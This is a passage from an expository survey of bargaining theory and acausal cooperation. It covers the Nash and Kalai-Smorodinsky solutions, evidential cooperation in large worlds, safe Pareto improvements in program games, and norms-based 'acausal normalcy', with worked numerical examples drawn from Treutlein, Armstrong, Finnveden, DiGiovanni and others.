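The Nash bargaining solution doesn't depend on the scale used for each agent's payoffs. An agent's gain from an outcome is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get with no compromise. The solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains, among those that leave no agent below its disagreement payoff. Doubling all of one agent's payoffs doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest.

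The main alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the two solutions when two agents divide one unit of a resource. The first agent's payoff is its share, the second's is the square root of its share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The table also shows the division with the highest total payoff.

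| Rule | First agent receives | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

All three divisions are Pareto optimal, and each corresponds to a different set of weights. For the Nash solution, the weight on an agent's payoff is 1 divided by its gain, which here gives weights of 1.5 and 1.73. Agents that calculate the same Nash solution therefore arrive at the common weights that Treutlein's theorem requires.

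Treutlein prefers the Nash solution as a Schelling point, partly because it follows from a few plausible axioms. One is that removing options nobody would have chosen shouldn't change the result. In a well-known model where two impatient players take turns making offers, the outcome also approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient.

Another reason concerns agents with the same values. Suppose two of three agents have the same values, and there is 1 extra point to divide between those values and the third agent's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half a point to each set of values. The Nash solution counts the shared gain twice in the product, so it gives the shared values two-thirds. Treutlein finds the equal split wrong because two of the three agents hold the same values.

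The argument for convergence is weaker than the argument for the axioms. Treutlein acknowledges that the argument for convergence rests on a judgement that it is psychologically plausible that if one agent looks for plausible axioms and finds these, similar agents will too.

### Weighting types that may not exist

An agent that doesn't know who else exists can't multiply the gains of the actual parties, as the Nash solution requires, so Treutlein adapts a version that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1972 for players with private information. This version multiplies the gains of all possible types, each raised to the power of that type's prior probability. A type's gain is its expected payoff, given its own posterior beliefs, minus its disagreement payoff.

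In the earlier example, where one type was three times as common as the other, prior weights gave the common type 0.92 and the rare type 0.39. Equal weights would lower the common type's figure to about 0.88 and raise the rare type's to about 0.48.

Harsanyi and Selten's weights have the advantage that the result doesn't depend on how finely the modeller divides the types. Suppose the modeller splits the common type into three types that differ only in some irrelevant detail, each with a prior probability of 1/4. With equal weights, the common values would count three times instead of once, and the result would move to 0.92 and 0.39. With prior weights, the result is 0.92 and 0.39 both before and after the split.

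The common weights apply to expected payoffs, so agents that agree on them may still appear to favour themselves. Suppose each of two equally common types thinks that another civilisation shares its type with probability 0.75. A favour from type 1 counts for 0.75 in type 1's expected payoff and 0.25 in type 2's. With equal weights on the two types' expected payoffs, each civilisation should care three times as much about its own values. With square-root returns, it spends 90% of its resources on them. This split is efficient here, although it was wasteful when the two agents were certain to exist. An agent needs to know the other types' beliefs as well as their values to find the efficient split, which is one reason Treutlein assumes a common prior.

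### Deals from before anyone existed

Harsanyi and Selten's version uses the prior only to choose among deals that benefit every type once agents know their own types. A more radical proposal is that agents keep any deal they would have accepted before they knew their own type, or even before they existed. Everyone would then maximise a single joint utility function, which would settle how to weight their individual utilities.

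Suppose a coin toss determines which of two possible agents will exist. Whichever one exists can provide 2 points for the other's values by giving up 1 point for its own. Before the toss, a promise to do this is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points to each set of values. After the toss, the agent that exists loses 1 point by keeping the promise, and the other agent, which would have made the same sacrifice for it, does not exist.

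Armstrong sets such deals aside because an agent knows its own values from the moment it exists, so it can never commit to a deal before learning them. Armstrong compares the deals to insurance that always arrives too late. An agent that refuses such a deal also has no reason to change its mind later, since it loses nothing by refusing. By contrast, an agent that expects to face a coin toss can benefit from committing in advance, so it has a selfish reason to become the kind of agent that keeps such commitments.

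There are also practical objections. Agents would need a common prior over everyone who might have existed, and it is unclear how much effort they should put into excluding logically impossible agents.

Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent might suspect that someone is simulating it to negotiate on behalf of an agent that doesn't exist yet. A large network of agents might enforce the deal. Or the worlds in which the coin landed the other way might be real, which would make the deal ordinary acausal trade.

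The argument doesn't refute the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned anything, even if it doesn't benefit now. Armstrong grants that there may be arguments for this view from symmetry or rationality, and denies only that self-interest supports the deal. The disagreement matters most when types are strongly correlated. If one coin toss gives every civilisation in the universe the same type, agents that know their own type have nothing to gain from trade. With square-root returns, a deal made before the toss would raise the expected payoff for both sets of values by 41%.

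### What happens without a deal

Bargaining solutions measure gains from a disagreement point, the outcome if negotiations fail. Agents that never negotiate have no negotiations to fail, so their disagreement point must be defined another way. The natural choice is the Nash equilibrium in which every agent pursues its own values. John Nash also proposed a threat point, where each player chooses what it would do without a deal in order to improve its share of the deal.

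Treutlein shows that threats can leave a player worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. The first two columns of the example are the prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to each standard payoff. The column player can also punish. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Row defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

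Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium and gives each player 3 points. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 4. But if the column player threatens to punish, the disagreement point becomes −3 for the row player and 2 for the column player, because carrying out the threat would leave the row player 6 points worse off than mutual defection and the column player 1 point worse off.

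The bargaining solution then has the row player cooperate while the column player defects three-quarters of the time. The row player gets 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would get in the Nash equilibrium. The column player gets 4.75, 2.75 above its disagreement payoff.

Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL, because nobody issues any and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. But an outcome where the row player gives in can still be a dependency equilibrium, if that player believes that refusing is correlated with being punished.

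### When a subgroup does better alone

The Nash equilibrium causes a different problem with more than two agents, because some may prefer a smaller deal that leaves out the rest. Treutlein calls a compromise stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving.

In one example, agents 1 and 2 can each produce 3 points for themselves alone, 2.5 for each of the two of them, or 2 for each of the three agents. Agent 3 can produce 3 points for itself or 0.5 for each of the others.

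| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Agents 1 and 2 cooperate alone | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Agent 3 gains the most from the bargaining solution but does nothing for anyone else. Agents 1 and 2 would do better by ignoring it. The outcome in the last row is stable and leaves agent 3 no worse off than with no deal.

Sometimes no stable compromise gives everyone at least their Nash equilibrium payoff. In another of Treutlein's examples, agent 3 happens to benefit when agents 1 and 2 pursue their separate goals, but not when they pursue a goal that only the two of them share.

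| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A compromise among all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Agents 1 and 2 cooperate alone | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The compromise in the second row benefits everyone, but agents 1 and 2 would abandon it for 8 points each. An equal deal that lets agent 3 keep its 15 points can give the other two at most 6.33 each. Agent 3's 15 points depend on the others failing to cooperate with each other, so it should expect fewer in a world where agents cooperate.

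Treutlein proves that some stable compromise always exists when payoffs are additively separable. The proof assumes that a subgroup that leaves expects the remaining agents to respond with whichever of their own efficient plans is worst for the subgroup, though not with outright threats. Treutlein then suggests setting the disagreement point at what each agent could secure alone under that assumption, so that the bargaining solution would be stable.

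That suggestion fails in both examples. In the first, the new disagreement point is still 3 points each, so the bargaining solution is the same unstable one. In the second, it is 5 points each, and the Nash bargaining solution gives the agents 7, 7 and 11, but agents 1 and 2 could still get 8 each by cooperating only with each other. Starting from payoffs that are already stable works, because if everyone does at least as well as before, nobody has a new reason to leave. But there may be many stable outcomes, and the agents would need to choose the same one.

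### When agents use different solutions

Agents may agree to cooperate and still disagree about what is fair. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) finds that agents following a shared norm of cooperation still have to bargain over which efficient outcome to aim for. Without an explicit way to coordinate, it is unclear which conception of justice they would apply. If they can't agree, they go back to the Nash equilibrium.

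In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where players follow different principles for choosing a compromise. In their basic example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach has the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for whoever does worse. Using a shared coin toss to pick the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two players' payoffs. Each option has a reasonable principle behind it, but players who follow different principles may both get nothing.

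Experiments have paired learning agents that trained separately. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games with several cooperative outcomes, they did somewhat worse even when they had trained on the same idea of fairness, and much worse when they had trained on different ones. Some agents also mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

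Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles and let it switch principles when its counterpart seemed to be following a different one. Coordination failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two principles will follow whichever one a stubborn counterpart insists on, so flexibility makes it easier to exploit. Switching also requires agents to watch each other play, which acausal traders can't do.

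A mismatch can do less harm in acausal trade than in the concert game. In the square-root example, agents that each favoured themselves by 2 to 1 still got 82% of the possible gain. But an agent that splits its resources equally gets less than its no-deal payoff of 1 if its counterpart favours itself by more than about 3.3 to 1. Treutlein lists the general size of such losses as an open question.

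### Improvements that don't need a shared idea of fairness

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes safe Pareto improvements, which change how players act so that nobody does worse than they would have by default, whatever the default turns out to be. Players can agree to one without agreeing on a fair division or predicting how they would otherwise have played.

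The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of agents that bargain as before but, if bargaining fails, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the earlier territorial dispute, this would save each country the 0.1 points it loses by fighting, without either giving up bargaining power.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé, examines whether self-interested players would choose such improvements in a program game. In its example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot gives their owners 3 and 1 points, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 each. If the assistants pick different slots, nobody gets anything. This can still happen when the assistants can read each other's code. Each owner may expect the other's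 program to yield to a firm demand, so both submit programs that always insist on their own favourite slot.

The proposed remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It contains a default program and first works out what would happen if both players' defaults ran. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise each runs its default. Two programs with uncompromising defaults could therefore both move to the third slot. An owner loses nothing by adding renegotiation, as long as other programs don't punish programs that have it.

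The owners still have to name the same improvement, which brings back part of the original problem. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program announce a whole set of improvements it would accept, depending on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The owners have to use the same rule, but they have no conflict of interest over which one, because each can adjust its program's set to make up for any difference between rules.

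Under these assumptions, every player gets at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the scheduling game, this is 1 point each instead of nothing. A player can safely accept that much because doing so never gives its counterpart more than it could already have got. If the player also accepted outcomes even better for the counterpart, the counterpart would have a reason to hold out for them. The players are not guaranteed more than this, and they may never reach an outcome worth 4 points in total.

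This result requires players to know each other's payoffs, read each other's code and recognise programs that can renegotiate. They must also be certain that nobody will punish them for accepting these extra improvements, and they must accept them when their own expected payoff is the same either way. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé think conditional disclosure could extend the method to private payoffs, but they leave this for future work.

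Later research relaxes some of these requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that other players or an outside observer can check by watching the game, so nobody has to read code. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), players make a joint, binding commitment to play a "token game", whose moves are only words, and then act in the real game according to its result. They design the token game to have the same structure as the original, but with every outcome better for everyone than its counterpart. If they play it as they would have played the original, they all gain, whatever they believe about how the original would have gone.

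Acausal traders can't make a joint commitment or check afterwards whether a counterpart kept one. Simulating a renegotiation, like simulating disclosure, doesn't show which counterpart is real.

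## Where a prior over unseen partners could come from

Treutlein's compromises, Armstrong's gifts and the choice between PrudentBot and FairBot all depend on how common each kind of counterpart is, and the results take those frequencies as given. Someone entering a tournament can estimate them from earlier tournaments, but an agent that has never met any of its counterparts has no such record. Its counterparts may also have made different estimates.

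### What a common prior assumes

Under the common-prior assumption, all players start from the same probabilities and disagree only because they have different information. In the example with trading and self-sufficient agents, each type thinks its counterpart is probably like itself. Both beliefs come from the same table, so each type can see why the other believes what it does.

Firms in the same market have some reason to end up with similar priors, since they see the same prices and lose money when they are wrong. Civilisations in separate universes share no data and never find out if they have misjudged each other. Their priors might still match if pure reasoning led every careful thinker to the same starting probabilities, but it is far from clear that it does.

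Suppose there are 100 civilisations of two kinds, A and B. Each can give up some points to provide twice as many for the other kind's values. They all agree that a deal is fair if both sets of values gain equally, which requires the two kinds to give the same total. But the A's start from a theory of life that implies there are 60 A's and 40 B's, while the B's start from one that implies there are 40 A's and 60 B's. The A's therefore think each B should give 1.5 points for every point an A gives, while the B's think each A should give 1.5 points for every point a B gives.

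If every civilisation gives 1 point and expects 1.5 from each member of the other kind, the A's expect their values to gain 40 × 1.5 × 2 − 60 = 60 points. Because each B gives only 1 point, the gain by the A's own count is 40 × 2 − 60 = 20. The B's are in the same position, so both kinds gain something but think the other has given too little. If each kind believed that it had 70 members, each would expect to lose unless every member of the other kind gave at least 1.17 times as much as each of its own, so no deal could satisfy both.

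A common prior can produce the same disagreement. The two kinds might start out believing that either is equally likely to be the more common one, and each might then treat its own existence as evidence that it is. They could still settle what is fair by reasoning from the prior they shared, which agents with different priors cannot do.

### Evolution, simulation and a sample of one

Oesterheld argues that people can get at least weak evidence about what distant cooperators value. Evolved creatures mostly descend from ancestors that tried to survive, and creatures with limited knowledge of their surroundings have to learn from reward and punishment, so concern about something like pleasure and pain may be widespread. A civilisation that values expansion will also probably end up with more resources than one that doesn't, so a trader should consider both how many supporters each value has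 and how many resources they control.

An agent with enough computing power could simulate many histories of life and count how often different values emerge, which is all it needs for a prior over those values. If a value emerged in about half of all histories, an estimate of that share from 100 independent runs would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Choosing the starting conditions is harder, because the agent needs a prior over planets and chemistries before it can run any simulations.

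Every agent can use its own type as evidence about unseen partners. Suppose every civilisation is either an A or a B, and an A thinks it equally likely that A's make up 80% or 20% of the total. Before considering its own type, it gives any other civilisation a 50% chance of being an A. But if it treats itself as a randomly chosen civilisation, it is four times as likely to be an A if the share is 80% as if it is 20%, so it raises its probability for the 80% share to 0.8. The chance that another civilisation is an A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A B that reasons the same way gives another civilisation a 0.68 chance of being a B.

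| Shares the agent considers equally likely for its own kind | Probability that another civilisation is of its kind |
|---|---|
| 50% only | 50% |
| 60% or 40% | 52% |
| 80% or 20% | 68% |
| 95% or 5% | 90.5% |

The less an agent knows about the share of each kind of civilisation, the more its own existence raises the weight it gives to its own kind. With square-root returns, raising that weight from 50% to 68% cuts the gain from trade from 41% to 11%. In this example, observing one independent civilisation of the other kind would exactly cancel the effect. A human can't cancel it by observing billions of other humans, because all humans share a single evolutionary origin.

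A commenter on *Invitation to comment on a draft*, a forum post about multiverse-wide cooperation, similarly objected that predicting alien values in any detail means generalising from one case, and suggested leaving the task to a future AI. Oesterheld also expects smarter descendants to be better at predicting these values, and recommends ensuring that they take part in this kind of cooperation.

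### Norms instead of partners

Andrew Critch, who proved that length-limited FairBots can cooperate, thinks focusing on individual partners is a mistake. In his view, called "acausal normalcy", a civilisation should ask which norms a broad population of reasoning agents would endorse. If it does something many of them value, many can reward it at once. Civilisations can also influence these norms, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade.

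The best argument for this approach is that it requires less knowledge. Suppose a favour gives 2 points to civilisations of one kind and nothing to the rest, while following a norm gives every civilisation 0.5 points. If the two are equally hard to provide, the favour does more good only if that kind makes up more than a quarter of the population. An agent that can't estimate that share within a factor of ten may still be confident that the norm helps almost everyone.

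Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. A rule against entering someone's home uninvited seems more likely to be widespread than a rule about following each season's fashions. On a larger scale, a civilisation might be expected to get another's consent before visiting it.

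The agents don't have to simulate each other to reach agreement, because they can use a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone supports a certain norm. Suppose the agents are disposed to support it if they can prove the sentence "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". Their support follows in three steps:

1. If *x* is true, the sentence is true as well, so any proof of *x* can be extended into a proof of the sentence.
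2. Given the agents' disposition, a proof of the sentence is enough to make *x* true. So if *x* is provable, *x* is true.
3. Step 2 has just proved the sentence, so the agents support the norm.

The lemma works for any norm, though, including the one about fashion, so it doesn't determine which norm agents should agree on. It shows only that agents with the right disposition can agree without an endless regress. To choose a norm, Critch relies on what seems broadly agreeable, and regards human moral philosophy as a rough attempt to work this out. But calling a norm broadly agreeable is still a claim about the population, and human moral philosophy comes from the same sample of one.

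Another objection is that the norms that emerge may favour the powerful. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would gain little from a norm against invasion. If it were unsure of its rank, it would have some reason to support the norm, but not necessarily as much as a weaker civilisation has.

It can also be hard to tell whether agents care about a norm for its own sake. People may have valued monogamy partly because it limited disease, and a civilisation with good medicine wouldn't benefit them by practising it. Agreement among agents with the right disposition also doesn't bind other agents, and Critch doesn't claim that agents will follow these norms automatically.

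The case for norms is strongest for an agent with a vague prior, because such an agent should prefer actions whose value depends little on the exact share of each kind of partner. But a norm that suits everyone may bring smaller gains than a trade between agents that can each easily help the other.

### Deals between unlike agents

To make such a trade without contact, agents with different options have to decide what each should give. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests that they compare methods of deciding instead of individual actions. Each agent looks for an efficient, fair joint plan that the others can easily find and that everyone expects to be better than pursuing only their own values. The agents may have very different parts in the plan, but the decision to use this method is much the same for all of them.

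In one example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount of his own money. Each thinks following the method makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it too. If the plan has Bob send $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × 2.33 − 1, or about $0.17, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 2.33, also about $0.17.

Finnveden derives a general condition for cases where at least one side can adjust the size of its gift. Let *c*_AB be how much Alice thinks her following the plan raises the probability that Bob follows it, and *c*_BA the same for Bob. An agent's leverage is the amount the other gains for each unit the agent gives up. A plan that benefits both exists if and only if

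*c*_AB × *c*_BA × Alice's leverage × Bob's leverage > 1.

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

Suppose Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while either costs Bob $6 to make. Alice can give up one paperclip to provide six staples, and Bob can give up one staple to provide one paperclip. If each raises the other's probability of cooperating by only 10 percentage points, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than 1, so no deal is possible.

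In a large universe with many agents like Alice and many like Bob, most of what Alice's values lose comes from other paperclip makers who also follow the plan. The condition therefore uses the ratio of her influence over staple makers to her influence over paperclip makers instead. If she raises the probability that each other paperclip maker follows the plan by 20 percentage points, this ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The same holds for Bob, so the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, and a deal is possible. If the two groups are equally large, each staple maker has to give up between 2 and 3 staples for every paperclip that a paperclip maker gives up.

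Group size doesn't affect whether a deal exists, because the smaller group can give more to compensate. But this works only if both groups agree on their relative sizes, and Finnveden points out that they may not if each agent treats its own existence as evidence about those sizes. If paperclip makers think they outnumber staple makers by 5 to 4, and staple makers think the reverse, no deal is acceptable to both. Paperclip makers then want at least 2.5 staples given up per paperclip, and staple makers will give up at most 2.4.

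Agents can have reason to cooperate even when no two of them influence each other. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of replies to common objections to ECL, considers a circle in which Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie and Charlie influences Alice. It recommends that Alice help Charlie, the agent who influences her. If everyone follows the same rule, Bob helps Alice. Because Alice influences Bob, helping Charlie makes it more likely that Bob helps her.

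The method can also lead to the wrong plan. In another of Finnveden's examples, two agents can each give the other $3, but each gift costs the giver and a third agent $1 each. If both give, each gains $2 and the third agent loses $2. The third agent would rather nobody cooperated, and no transfer can compensate it while leaving the other two as well off. The method assumes that an agent who refuses a deal should expect the others to pursue only their own values, but these two would cooperate with each other even if the third agent refused.

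### Whether agents that decide alike want the same things

In the paperclip example, agents influence their own kind twice as strongly as the other kind. The gap may be much larger. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. It concludes that ECL may not guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and probably doesn't guide those of advanced superintelligences either.

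Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a similar case, though Buhler no longer holds every view in it and considers DiGiovanni's version better. For their decisions to be correlated, two agents must process evidence in similar ways and have seen similar evidence, as well as share a decision theory. That similarity in evidence and how they process it usually comes from a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which also shapes values.

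Buhler asks whether Alice's decision after lunch is more likely to match her own decision before lunch or that of an unrelated agent elsewhere in the universe who also accepts evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Most people would choose the earlier Alice, but she has the same values as the later Alice, so the two have nothing to trade. Even the earlier Alice might decide differently because of her mood or because a different person had explained the problem to her.

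A few agents with other values might still decide as Alice does. But they would have come to do so by unusual routes, so Alice couldn't assume that their values were typical of cooperators in general. To learn their values, she might need simulations that tracked tiny differences in their histories, and these could take more resources than the trade was worth. Buhler concludes that she should pursue her own values unless she finds good evidence about theirs.

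Finnveden's condition shows how large the gap between the two kinds of correlation has to be before it rules out trade. If each side's influence over the other kind of agent is a fraction *r* of its influence over its own kind, trade requires the product of the two sides' leverages to exceed 1/*r*². With the standard payoffs, each side has a leverage of 2, so *r* must be above one-half. In Oesterheld's example of agents that can do 100 times as much for each other's goals as for their own, *r* only has to be above 1%. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore most serious for trades with modest gains. The toy model in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, also compares what an agent loses through others who share its values with what it gains from those who don't.

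High leverage doesn't help an agent that has no idea whom to benefit. In a passage that Buhler quotes, Oesterheld had already granted that it seems impractical to work out what distant cooperators would want people to do about mass surveillance or abortion. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that the agents one can cooperate with, even if few, may have values roughly representative of a larger group. It recommends actions that benefit many kinds of agents without giving up much of one's own values, and leaves the details for later. It also reports Oesterheld's estimate that acting on ECL is worth as much to him as multiplying the resources behind his values by 1.5 to 5.

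Neither side has direct evidence about whether correlated agents' values are typical. Buhler's argument from common origins gives some reason to think they aren't. Broadly beneficial actions are the best response to that uncertainty, but an agent might well choose them without ECL.

### Correlations that nobody can check

Two agents may agree about everything they can observe and still disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated. Suppose Alice and Bob can read each other's programs, but the programs are too complicated to predict with certainty. Alice asks how likely Bob's program is to cooperate if hers does. Her program's output is a mathematical fact she doesn't yet know, so at least one of the cases she considers is impossible.

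Nobody can check a claim about an impossible case by calculation, because the calculation would start from a contradiction. For example, no calculation can settle whether Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true if a digit of π that is actually 4 were 9. Agents judge such questions with rules of thumb learned from mathematics they can check. Two agents may predict real mathematics equally well and still give different answers about impossible cases.

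A wrong prediction about a counterpart can prevent cooperation without either agent finding out why. Alice might decide against committing to cooperate because she predicts that Bob's program would respond badly. Bob would have responded by cooperating, and he predicted as much. Both predictions are about what would happen if Alice made the commitment, so neither is tested when she doesn't, and the same thing can happen next time.

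Conversation may not solve the problem. If Alice says she will cooperate when Bob says "coconut", Bob still has to judge how her program would act if he said it and if he didn't. Occasionally cooperating at random would give agents some evidence about the untested cases, but could also disrupt cooperation that already works. This randomness wouldn't help acausal traders, who would never see the results.

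Capable agents may converge on the same rules of thumb because those rules predict mathematics efficiently. Any competent agent should expect a near-exact copy of itself to act as it does. Convergence is less certain among agents that differ in many ways, and those agents have the most to trade.

Some disagreements don't prevent a deal, because Finnveden's condition for a large universe depends only on relative influence. If Alice halves both her estimates, the deal is still possible. But if she thinks her influence over staple makers is 30% of her influence over paperclip makers, instead of 50%, the product falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Then no plan looks worthwhile to both sides, even if Bob's estimates haven't changed.
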